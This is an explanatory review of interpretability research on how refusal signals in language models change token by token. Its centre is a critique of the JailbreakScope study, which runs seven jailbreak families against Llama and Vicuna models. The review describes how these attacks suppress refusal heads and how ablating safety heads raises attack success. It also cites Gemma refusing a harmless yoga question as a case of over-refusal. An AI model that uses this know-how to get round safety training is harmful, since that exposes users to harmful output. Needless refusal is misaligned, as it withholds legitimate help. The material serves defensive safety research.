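# Tracking safety signals token by token: joint analysis of representations and circuits during text generation

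## Recording a model's internal activity while it writes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. AI safety researchers study activations because some of them track things that the finished text may not show, such as whether the model represents a request as harmful or is about to refuse it. These properties can change during a response, as when a model opens with an apology and then supplies what the user asked for.

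Much of the published work records a model's activity only at the point where the response begins. In *JailbreakScope*, a study of prompts that get round a model's safety training, He, Wang and colleagues argue that this misses changes later in the response. They track two signals throughout the response. The first is what the activations encode, which researchers call the model's representations, and the second is how much particular components of the network push the output towards refusal or compliance. A set of components that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit, though some studies use the word for a handful of components whose connections nobody has traced. Recording both signals for the same tokens lets a researcher check whether they change together, and which changes first.

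### From one token to the next

The model first replaces each token of its input with a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. At token position t, layer ℓ updates it as follows:

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

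An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the earlier positions' "value" vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to produce one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

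The causal mask in the attention heads lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so position 50 can use positions 1 to 50 but not position 51. Later tokens therefore don't change earlier activations, which allows inference software to keep the old keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes each generation step with a cache as processing only the new token. Generation thus has two phases. The model processes the whole prompt at once during "prefill", then proceeds one token at a time during "decode".

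### Which token a score belongs to

The activation at position t comes from a computation that has processed token t and predicts token t+1, so a score computed from it could be assigned to either token. Studies that choose differently will place the same score one token apart. The simpler convention is to assign the score to token t, the token just processed. The score at token t then bears on the choice of token t+1.

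The difference matters most at the start of the response. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the first response token is at position 101, but the model predicts it from the activation at position 100. That position belongs to the prompt and usually holds a formatting marker that opens the model's turn. A plot that begins at position 101 therefore omits the activation that produced "Sorry" or "Sure". The activation at position 101 already reflects that token, so a classifier that detects a refusal there may be detecting little more than the token itself.

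A recording made during generation has no activation for the last token, because generation stops once the model emits that token and it is never fed back in. Consistent with this, *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training models, gives its per-token record of internal routing choices a length of one less than the number of tokens. A researcher who compares "the last token" in two recordings should check that the phrase refers to the same token in both.

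### Tools that read and tools that intervene

The commonest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. In its linear form the score at token t is

score(t) = w · h(t) + b

where h(t) is the activation at one layer, w is a vector of learned weights, and b is a constant. To train it, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, for instance harmful and harmless requests, and fits w and b so that the scores of the two groups come apart. The language model itself stays frozen. Whether a high score means "harmful" or "safe" depends only on which group received the positive label, and the studies differ on this.

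Probes are kept simple because a powerful classifier could learn to solve the task by itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the model. Lee and Kondor (2026) add a mathematical reason in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Two networks with identical outputs can use different internal coordinates, and they prove that at the final layer, under mild conditions, those coordinates differ only by an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). A probe rewritten in the new coordinates should therefore still belong to the same family of probes. If the family must also be finite-dimensional, the only scalar candidates are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. The proof covers only the last layer, while most probes in safety work use earlier layers, so it supports the use of linear probes there but doesn't fully justify it. A failed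 linear probe also doesn't show that the information is missing. On one task that required comparing tokens, a degree-two probe beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, a standard measure of how well scores separate two classes.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and sends it straight to the unembedding, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, write this as

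z = W · LN(h) + c

where LN is the model's final normalisation, W the unembedding matrix, c a constant vector (zero in many models) and z the resulting logits. If "Sorry" heads the list at layer 20 of 32, the refusal is readable with twelve layers still to go. The method is crude in early layers, which need not use the same coordinates as the last one. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

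Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to the output of a single component. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final logit of any word splits into one share per component, provided the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. For safety work the useful quantity is a difference:

refusal contribution = (component's output · unembedding of "Sorry") − (component's output · unembedding of "Sure")

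If a head adds 2.1 to the logit of "Sorry" and 0.4 to that of "Sure", its refusal contribution is the difference, 1.7. A negative value would mean that the head favours "Sure" over "Sorry". The researcher chooses the two words, and the choice matters more as the response goes on, because by the three-hundredth token neither word is a likely continuation.

All three tools read activations without changing the computation, which limits what they can establish. A probe shows that a classifier can recover some information from an activation, but later layers may not use that information. Direct logit attribution comes closer to a causal account because it measures what a component adds to the output, but it misses effects that pass through later components. A head in layer 10 might add nothing directly to either word's logit and still supply the vector that a head in layer 20 depends on.

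Researchers test what causes a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. In ablation, they remove or scale down a component's output and look for a change in behaviour. In activation patching, they take two runs, such as one in which the model refuses and one in which it complies, and copy an activation from the first into the second at the same layer and a matching position. If the model now refuses, that activation was enough to cause the refusal. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, score a patch by the percentage of the gap between the two runs that it closes, and a negative score means the patch widened the gap.

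Ablating every head separately at every token is impractical. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so covering 1,000 tokens would take about a million runs. Ablating a head while the model is writing also changes the text, after which token 200 of one run no longer corresponds to token 200 of the other. Holding the text fixed avoids this, but then the experiment measures a shift in the model's predictions rather than what it would have written. The practical compromise is to record the correlational signals at every token and intervene at a few chosen places.

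A separately trained network can decompose an activation into sparse features, which are many learned units with only a few active at a time. Researchers can track a feature's strength as they would a probe score, switch the feature off as they would ablate an attention head, or link features into an attribution graph, which estimates how the features influence one another and the output.

### Live capture and replay

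There are two ways to obtain the activations for a whole response. Live capture saves them while the model generates. Replay feeds the prompt and the completed response back through the model and records every position in one pass.

In exact arithmetic, the activations recorded during generation and those from a replay of the full text must agree because of the causal mask. In the first layer, the vector at position 400 depends only on tokens 1 to 400. The second layer computes its vector at position 400 from first-layer vectors at positions 1 to 400, so it also depends only on those tokens, and the same holds for every later layer. Tokens 401 to 1,100 therefore don't affect position 400 in the replay.

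Computers round, however, so the order of operations can change the result, and (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Chodavarapu and Xu trace the discrepancy between cached and uncached runs to this rounding, since the two kinds of run use different computational routines and add the same terms in different orders. The runs chose identical tokens in 32-bit arithmetic. The size of the effect in 16-bit arithmetic is unclear from their paper because the average divergence differs about a hundredfold between two of its tables.

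*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement. Lorup gave a 14-billion-parameter model 200 science questions, stopped each response at a fixed point, and compared the cache built up during generation with one rebuilt from the same tokens in a single pass. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the two caches differed by a median of 1.2 per cent, but they always produced the same next token. When the model kept writing from each cache, 166 of the 200 pairs of continuations eventually diverged, typically after 88 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, none did. Lorup then patched the complete cache from each version into the other in 24 selected divergent cases, and in all of them the continuation depended on which cache the model used. He found the same result in all 43 cases when he repeated the test on a later version of the model.

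Replay is less affected than the 166 divergences suggest. They arose because the model went on writing, and one changed word led to others. A replay that only reads a finished response keeps every token fixed, so the discrepancy cannot grow this way. There is still an error of roughly 1% in the cached keys and values, measured on one model family. Lorup did not measure probe scores. An error of that size should hardly change the shape of a trajectory (the sequence of values that one signal takes over the tokens of a response), but it could move a score that is close to a threshold across it.

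*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) found that pattern in a related problem, identifying which tokens of a mathematical solution determine whether it is correct. It compared resuming the model's live state with feeding the text in afresh on vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The first log-probability after the restart matched bit for bit in 61 to 94 per cent of cases when the state was resumed, but in only 2.6 to 5.7 per cent when the text was re-fed. The errors were small and showed no detectable bias, so they had little effect on averages over many tokens, but lists of "critical tokens" picked by a threshold were less reliable.

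Batching is part of the cause. An inference engine processes many users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When Matteson repeated his test on one model with routines that keep the order constant for any batch size, the discrepancy vanished. Another remedy, from Lorup, is to replay the response one token at a time. In all 12 cases where he tried this under the original settings, the rebuilt cache matched the live one exactly. This is slower than a single pass, but a researcher can do it on a sample as a check on the rest.

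Mixture-of-experts models need more care because a router at each layer sends every token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a rounding error can change which expert it chooses when two score almost equally. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine and passed them through a second. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens took a different route in at least one layer. When the researchers recorded the original routes and imposed them on the second pass, the gap between the two engines' predictions fell by half, to nearly the level of an ordinary model. A study of individual components that replays text without the recorded routes may attribute work to an expert that was not used when the text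 was generated.

Some mismatches between a replay and the original run come from differences in setup rather than rounding order. Many services quantise their models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, so a replay on the full-precision weights records a slightly different model. If someone steered the model during generation by adding a vector to its activations, the replay has to add the same vector at the same positions. Otherwise it records how the unsteered model processes the steered model's text. The replay also needs the complete prompt, including system instructions. Researchers should save the token IDs along with the text, because the same sentence can split into tokens in more than one way.

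### What a recording costs

For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a width of 4,096, storing one residual-stream vector per layer at 2 bytes a number takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes a token. Storing each head's output separately, at the full width it has when it enters the residual stream, takes 32 times as much, or about 8.4 MB a token.

| What to store | Bytes per token | For 20,000 tokens |
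|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers | 262,144 | 5.24 GB |
| Every head's projected output | 8,388,608 | 168 GB |
| Every head's output before projection | 262,144 | 5.24 GB |
| Three scores of 4 bytes each | 12 | 240 KB |

The third row saves space because each head in a model of this shape first produces a vector of only 128 numbers, which a fixed matrix then expands to full width. A researcher who keeps the short vector can redo the expansion later. The last row is the smallest by a factor of more than 20,000, but someone who has saved only three scores cannot train a new probe on the same recording. Desai and colleagues calculate that a larger example, with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 1,500 tokens, needs 1.97 GB for each type of activation.

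Computation can go to waste more easily than storage. The naive way to follow a signal is to run the model on the whole text so far, note the activation at the end, add a token and start over. With a prompt of P tokens and a response of n, that processes

nP + n(n − 1)/2

token positions. For P = 100 and n = 1,000 the total is 100,000 + 499,500 = 599,500. One replay covers the same ground in about 1,100, and live capture adds no positions at all to those that generation already requires. The gap widens with length, because the second term grows as the square of n. At 20,000 generated tokens the naive method needs some 202 million positions against about 20,100.

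Desai and colleagues timed two logit-lens tools over 100 tokens on an eight-billion-parameter model. A tool that ran the model again for each layer took 166 seconds. Their own version, which saves one slice of activations per layer and token during a single cached pass and does the projection at the end, took 4 seconds.

Researchers sometimes run a model repeatedly to answer a causal question. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested at which sentence of its reasoning a model settles on an answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, which takes up to n + 1 passes for n sentences. They then trained a probe on the results, using the activation at the last token of each sentence, so that new responses needed only one pass. The probe estimates what the cuts would have shown, and it inherits any errors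 in the results it was trained on.

### Capture tools

Researchers usually record a model's internal activity with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces its output. The hook can save or alter that output. The libraries TransformerLens and NNsight, the latter described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), give researchers this kind of access to models with public weights.

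Recording activations is harder in fast inference engines. Much of their speed comes from CUDA graphs, which *CoRun* (2026) describes as recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine can relaunch with one command. An ordinary Python hook is not part of the recording, so it does not run when the engine relaunches the sequence. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* lists other obstacles, including that an engine joins tokens from many requests into one long row, splits long prompts into chunks, and spreads a large model over several GPUs. Anyone recording activations therefore has to track which response and token each one belongs to.

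Several tools now deal with this for vLLM. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, build the capture step into the CUDA graph. Their plug-in can save hidden states (the residual stream at chosen layers) or queries and keys, and it can also steer the model. They advise users to hook as little as possible, since every extra state takes memory and time. In its developers' own benchmark, *vLLM-Lens* is 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single GPU, although they expect a planned version of NNsight to close the gap. They also say that NNsight and TransformerLens are more flexible. ProjectDMX's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* announces a tool that captures attention projections, MLP activations and logits as well as the residual stream.

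vLLM also has a built-in function that writes the hidden states of selected layers to a file, together with the token numbers. Anyone who wants to follow a response should check one setting first. According to vLLM's *extract hidden states* page, the function saves only the prompt's activations by default, and the user has to switch on the option that includes the generated tokens.

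## A probe and two attention heads tracked together in JailbreakScope

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in activation space. They gave 13 models harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. They computed this difference at every layer and at each formatting token that follows the instruction, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. Erasing that direction from the residual stream made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions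 for 11 kinds of refusal and finds them distinct, although steering along them produces the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Safety training also acts mainly on the opening of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave safety-trained models and their base models the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. A refusing opening is enough to make even a base model look safe. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 test requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". If a safety-trained model doesn't refuse at the start, its training does little to stop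 it from giving a harmful answer later.

*JailbreakLens* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens after the opening in four models. A revised version of this preprint appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 as *JailbreakScope*, which added a fifth model and a measured correlation between the two signals.

### From a probe to two heads

The method starts with the probe. He and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had GPT-4 turn each one into a safe counterpart, so that "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". They trained on 70 per cent of the prompts, held back the rest, and used the activation at the last token of each prompt. At every layer they fitted three kinds of probe:

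- The linear probe is a single layer of learned weights.
- The cluster probe finds the average safe activation and the average harmful one, and checks which is nearer.
- The PCA probe uses the direction along which the activations vary most, with a cut-off halfway between the medians of the two groups.

Safe prompts are labelled +1 and harmful ones −1, so a high probe score means "safe". In Llama-2-7B, all three probes reach about 99 per cent accuracy from roughly the tenth layer on.

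Each probe supplies a direction v that points from harmful to safe. The next step turns that direction into two words. If u(w) is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token w, the affirmative token w₊ and the refusing token w₋ are

w₊ = the token with the largest v · u(w)

w₋ = the token with the largest −v · u(w)

For Llama-2-7B, the researchers give "Sure" and "Sorry", but "Sorry" matches their list of decoded tokens less closely than the formula suggests. The top refusing token in that list is "I" for the cluster probe, "cannot" for the PCA probe and "sight" for the linear probe, while "Sorry" comes fourth for the cluster probe. The list may come from a different layer than the one they used later, but they don't explain the difference. For Vicuna-7B, the pair is "Title" and "Unfortunately", and "Title" looks more like the start of a document than an agreement to help.

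With w₋ fixed as the refusing token and w₊ as the affirmative one, JailbreakScope computes the refusal contribution of every attention head and MLP layer. It averages these contributions over harmful prompts to look for components that produce refusals, and over safe prompts to look for components that produce affirmations.

To decide how many components to keep, JailbreakScope sorts their average scores and cuts the list at the largest gap. Suppose five heads score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.9. The largest gap is 1.5, just below the top head, so only that head is kept. The rule needs no hand-picked threshold, but it always finds a gap, even if importance is spread evenly over many heads. It also misses heads that act through later components, because direct attribution doesn't detect them.

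In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the procedure identifies L21H14 (layer 21, head 14) as the head that contributes most to refusal and L26H04 as the one that contributes most to affirmation. JailbreakScope also projects each head's output into the vocabulary. L21H14 favours "sorry" and fragments of similar words on harmful prompts, and "Hi", "Hello" and "welcome" on safe prompts. L26H04 favours "abstract" and "Introduction" on safe prompts. These lists suggest somewhat broader roles than "refusal" and "affirmation". L21H14 may supply several kinds of polite opening, including apologies, and L26H04 may help to start a structured document.

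The token-level scores are then recorded in a loop. Before the model picks each token, the probe scores the activation at the last position, and direct logit attribution scores the two heads there. As printed, the loop re-runs the whole prefix for each token, which a cache would avoid. It is unclear whether the plots include the first set of scores. The loop computes that set before the model has written anything, at the position that produces the first token, but the printed output starts with the second set. If the plots do the same, they omit the position on which the researchers trained the probe.

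### What the attacks do to the heads

He and colleagues applied seven published attacks from five families: gradient-based (GCG), evolutionary (AutoDAN and GPTFuzz), demonstration-based (DeepInception), rule-based (ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon) and multi-agent (PAIR). They tested these on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna 1.5. An automated judge identified the successful attacks, and people checked its verdicts. The attacks succeeded 22 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for the plain harmful requests.

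To compare heads, the researchers divide each score by a baseline. A value of 1 for the refusal head, written S−, equals its average on plain harmful requests. A value of 1 for the affirmation head, S+, equals its average on safe ones. They then combine the two into an "activation shift":

ΔA = [S+(x) − S+(safe)] + [S−(harmful) − S−(x)]

Both baselines equal 1 after the scaling, so they cancel and leave S+(x) − S−(x). A high value means the heads favour compliance. For DeepInception on Llama-2-7B, the difference is 1.0003 − 0.0997 = 0.9006, close to the value for safe prompts. For GPTFuzz, it is 0.0702 − 0.2817 = −0.2115.

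The table sets the shifts for two models beside the attacks' success rates, which He and colleagues report separately.

| Prompt | S+, Llama-2-7B | S−, Llama-2-7B | Shift, Llama-2-7B | Success, Llama-2-7B | Shift, Vicuna-7B | Success, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.08 | – | 0.57 | – |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 36% | 0.24 | 49% |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 41% | −0.25 | 44% |
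| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 37% | −0.50 | 68% |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 24% | −0.39 | 66% |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 30% | −0.17 | 52% |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.21 | 26% | −0.53 | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.74 | 23% | −0.18 | 56% |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | −1.02 | 0% | −0.84 | 3% |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the affirmation head. The affirmation head does strengthen in all 35 combinations of attack and model, though the gain for AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B is only 0.04. The refusal head is not always suppressed. On Llama-2-7B it stands at 0.9997 under both GCG and PAIR, almost equal to the harmful baseline of 1. On Vicuna-7B it is slightly above that baseline, at 1.0012 under ReNeLLM and 1.0005 under CodeChameleon. The researchers note in their discussion that there is no decrease under GCG,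 but still state the general rule.

The GCG case also shows that the combined measure can hide a conflict between the two heads. Both heads are near full strength but pull in opposite directions, so the shift is only −0.02, about what it would be if neither head did much. The logit lens results are consistent with this conflict. In the GCG example that the researchers decode, "Sure" and "Sorry" are both among the model's top five candidates, with "Sure" well ahead by the last few layers. It is therefore better to plot the two heads separately than to keep only their difference.

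Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. DeepInception's refusal score on Llama-2-7B is 0.0997 in the published table, 0.9997 in the accompanying text and −0.0997 in the preprint. With the preprint's negative sign, the shift would be about 1.10, slightly larger than the shift for safe prompts. The reported success rates of GCG and AutoDAN on the same model also rose from 4 per cent each in the preprint to 24 and 23 per cent in the final paper, without explanation.

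If these two heads determine whether an attack works, attacks with larger shifts should succeed more often. JailbreakScope doesn't test this, but its tables contain the data to do so. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between shift and success rate is 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, 0.54 for Llama-2-13B and 0.46 for Llama-3-8B. It is negative for Vicuna, at −0.68 for the 7B model and −0.40 for the 13B. CodeChameleon succeeds more often than any other attack on Vicuna-7B but has one of the lowest shifts. Seven attacks are too few to make any single correlation reliable, but the results give little reason to think that the same two heads control compliance in both families. The odd choice of "Title" as the affirmative token may partly explain the negative correlation for Vicuna-7B.

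### The correlation between the signals

The main quantitative result is a correlation, across attack prompts, between the heads' activation shift and the probability that the probe assigns to "safe", which He and colleagues call representation deception. The coefficients are 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, 0.77 for Llama-2-13B, 0.67 for Llama-3-8B, 0.64 for Vicuna-7B and 0.72 for Vicuna-13B (0.71 in the appendix).

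These are correlations across prompts. Each point in the scatter plot is one prompt, with one probe value and one shift, both defined on the prompt alone. The appendix adds only that the researchers averaged over three random seeds. The result therefore shows that prompts the probe scores as safer also tend to shift the heads towards compliance before the model writes anything. It doesn't show that the two signals rise and fall together during a response, because signals that are closely correlated across prompts can still change independently as the model generates tokens.

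The sample also appears to be small. He and colleagues report p-values but not the number of prompts. Under the usual test for a correlation, those p-values would fit roughly 16 to 29 prompts per model, or two to four per attack. With 16 prompts, a coefficient of 0.79 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.92, and even that interval assumes independent prompts, although prompts from the same attack resemble one another. The plot includes only responses that comply at once and responses that refuse and then comply. Because it includes no failed attacks, it can't show whether either signal distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

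How much of the agreement did the method build in? The probe reads the residual stream along v, and the head scores measure output along the difference between two unembedding vectors. Since the researchers chose those two tokens from v, the directions must be related:

v · [u(w₊) − u(w₋)] = largest v · u(w) − smallest v · u(w)

The right-hand side is positive by construction, so a head that writes along the "Sure" minus "Sorry" direction will tend to raise the probe score too, if the probe is applied at a later layer than the head. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for the correlation, although the correlation need not be high. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the two directions could be positively related and still far apart, and the linear probe's direction decodes into mostly meaningless tokens. A fairer test would subtract the head's own output from the residual stream before probing,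 or repeat the analysis with other heads and word pairs to see what correlation they produce.

In the preprint, He and colleagues take the token-level probe score from layer 25. L21H14 writes to the residual stream before that point, and L26H04 writes after it. Because of the causal mask and the order of the layers, L26H04 has no internal path to a layer-25 probe at the same token or any later one, so it can affect that probe only by changing which token the model writes. The final paper doesn't give the layer used for the correlation, but if it was also layer 25, L26H04 could not have influenced the probe values, because the model had not yet written a token. Any agreement between the two would have to come from something earlier that affects both. That fits poorly with the paper's summary, in which attacks act on the components and the components then shift the representations.

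### Responses that refuse first

Some responses comply from the first word, while others begin with a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot" and then supply the answer after a "However". In the scatter plot, the refuse-first prompts lie below the regression line, so the probe rates them as less safe than prompts the model answers directly at the same activation shift. He et al. infer that when the probe still detects harm although the heads have moved towards compliance, the model starts to refuse and then complies.

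This is He and colleagues' best case for recording both signals, since the heads alone would miss the difference. A simpler reading is that the probe predicts the refusal but doesn't explain why the model abandons it. They trained the probe, which reads the activation that produces the first response token, to separate prompts that the model normally answers from prompts that it normally refuses. A low score is therefore close to what one would expect when the response opens with "Sorry". The two heads are a small part of the network, and the rest also helps to choose the first word. The researchers also give no counts for the two groups and no measure of how far apart they lie.

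The trajectories are therefore the only evidence about what happens after the first word. The paper plots four pairs of trajectories for Llama-2-7B, and each pair shows the two heads and the probe score over one response.

- **Safe request:** The affirmation head stays active, the refusal head stays low, and the probe score remains on the safe side throughout.
- **Plain harmful request:** The refusal head rises sharply at the start while the affirmation head falls. The first tokens have negative probe scores, and the model refuses.
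- **DeepInception:** The refusal head never rises much and the probe score stays positive, so the response looks much like the safe one.
- **AutoDAN:** The refusal head rises at first, the probe score is negative, and the model apologises. Later the head falls back, the score stops being negative, and the model begins to supply what the prompt asked for.

An appendix adds plots for the other attacks, with one chosen prompt per method. These examples show that such patterns occur, but not how common they are. Establishing which signal moves first would require many responses on a common timeline.

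The AutoDAN trajectory is the most interesting and the hardest to interpret. The fall of the refusal head doesn't necessarily mark the point where the model stops refusing. In He and colleagues' description of the plain harmful request, the refusal head is also strong early in the response, but the model keeps refusing. Neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is likely once the apology is over, so the head score can fall whether the response goes on refusing or complies. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to compare refusals and refuse-first responses of similar length, starting from the end of the apology.

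A related problem is that He and colleagues trained the probe at the end of prompts but applied it to generated words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives reason to doubt that this transfer works well. In that study, researchers inserted the formatting tokens that open a model's turn into the middle of a response and probed the activations there. The signal of harm was far clearer at the inserted tokens than in the generated text around them, and it grew clearer as the response went on. A weak score on an ordinary word late in a response may therefore mean that the word is a poor place to probe.

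It's also uncertain what the probe detects. JailbreakScope describes it as the model's perception of harmfulness. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it. Models could still represent a request as harmful when an attack had suppressed the refusal. The JailbreakScope probe uses the last token of the prompt, and two of its three versions decode into words such as "Sure" and "cannot", so it may track the coming refusal more than the perceived harm. A model that the probe classes as "deceived" might therefore still recognise the request as harmful.

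The same doubt applies to the finding that the probes classify most attacks as safe in the first ten or so layers. The probes have not yet reached their full accuracy there, so a "safe" classification is weak evidence that an attack has hidden its harmfulness. Differences between attacks in later layers are more informative. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classify DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer, but classify AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers.

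### Evidence from switching heads off

JailbreakScope calls its attribution scores "causal effects" but never ablates L21H14 or L26H04. Other researchers have run ablation experiments of this kind, with mixed results.

The closest study is *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), which includes the same Llama-2-7B chat model. Its baseline attack succeeded on 16.0 per cent of AdvBench requests. Zeroing one, two and three "safety heads" raised this to 20.8, 27.1 and 34.0 per cent, while zeroing random heads gave 15.6. Zeroing three "continuation heads", which make the model more likely to continue the text, lowered it to 11.2. These results support the general idea that a few heads promote refusal and a few others counteract it. But about two-thirds of the attacks still failed with three safety heads zeroed, so a large part of the refusal must come from elsewhere.

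*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer and smaller model. Ablating any one of its 336 attention heads did not change the refusal rate. Faulty code can also produce a null result, but the study reports checking that its ablation took effect. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other. The Llama experiment measured models under attack, when refusal was already failing in some cases and a small change could alter the outcome in others. A model that refuses firmly may have enough spare capacity to keep refusing after losing any single head. The models also differ in size and training, and neither study shows which difference matters.

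In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), completely removing well-chosen heads reduced compliance with attacks and mostly preserved normal behaviour, but halving or doubling the output of heads had weak and inconsistent effects. If that holds for L21H14, a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 in its plot can't be taken to mean that its effect on refusal has halved.

Refusal may also form before these late-layer heads act. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) intervened at different layers and token positions in the prompt and recorded how often each intervention triggered a refusal. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the tokens immediately after the words that carry the request's meaning, and it weakened at later positions. L21H14 and L26H04 are in the last third of a 32-layer model, so they may mostly convert an outcome already determined in earlier layers into an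 apology or an opening line. If so, they would be useful as indicators but poor targets for a repair.

He and colleagues nevertheless propose both a detector that watches the probe and the heads at every token, and training or steering that acts only on the selected components, but they test neither. The high correlation also has a drawback for a detector, because a second signal adds most where it disagrees with the first. The refuse-first prompts, and attacks such as GCG where both heads are active, would be natural places to check whether the combination catches anything the probe misses.

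### Whether the pattern extends to newer models

The five models in JailbreakScope date from 2023 and early 2024, have at most 13 billion parameters, and answer without writing a chain of thought first. The Vicuna models are fine-tuned versions of Llama, and He and colleagues find the two heads at the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The positions in the two 13B models also match each other. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning barely changes the refusal circuit. It also means that the five models provide only three independent chances to find such heads.

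The refusal signal is less clear in Llama-3-8B, the most recent of the five models. Its refusal head reaches 0.56 on safe prompts, more than half strength, compared with −0.08 in Llama-2-7B. ReNeLLM, DeepInception and CodeChameleon all bring it below 0.56. In this model, a moderately active refusal head is therefore a poor indicator of whether a request is harmful.

Training methods have also changed, and some now target the shallowness that Qi and colleagues described. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training pushes down unsafe tokens at each position of a response. Its method raised the average of this measure over positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. In a model trained this way, the refusal signals could persist well beyond the opening, and the early peak and quick decline seen in Llama-2-7B might not appear.

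Nobody appears to have repeated the full JailbreakScope procedure on a current model, but several studies have examined parts of it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) studies Llama-3.1, Gemma and Qwen3 and finds that several heads within the attention blocks it selects contribute to changes in refusal, so a search that stops at one head per role could miss much of the effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that a replication should choose the position separately for each model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) is the closest parallel in reasoning models. It also combines a probe with an analysis of attention heads, but it follows the refusal signal through the model's thinking before the answer begins.

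## The loss of the refusal signal at the end of a model's thinking

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and a short, fixed string of formatting tokens marks the end of the thinking. The refusal signal can therefore change over hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer begins, whereas the chat models in JailbreakScope had to start with "Sorry" or "Sure" immediately. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, a preprint from October 2025, tracks a probe score through the thinking. In poorly aligned models, the score stays high almost to the end and then drops sharply at the closing tokens. The researchers interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that a few attention heads suppress at the last moment. Other studies give reason to doubt that the score measures an intention.

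### The cliff

The probe applies a linear function to the last layer's activation, then uses a function, σ, to map the result to a score between 0 and 1. A high score indicates refusal. The researchers trained the probe on the final-token activations of 256 examples, with refusals from AdvBench and ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. Validation accuracy was above 95 per cent.

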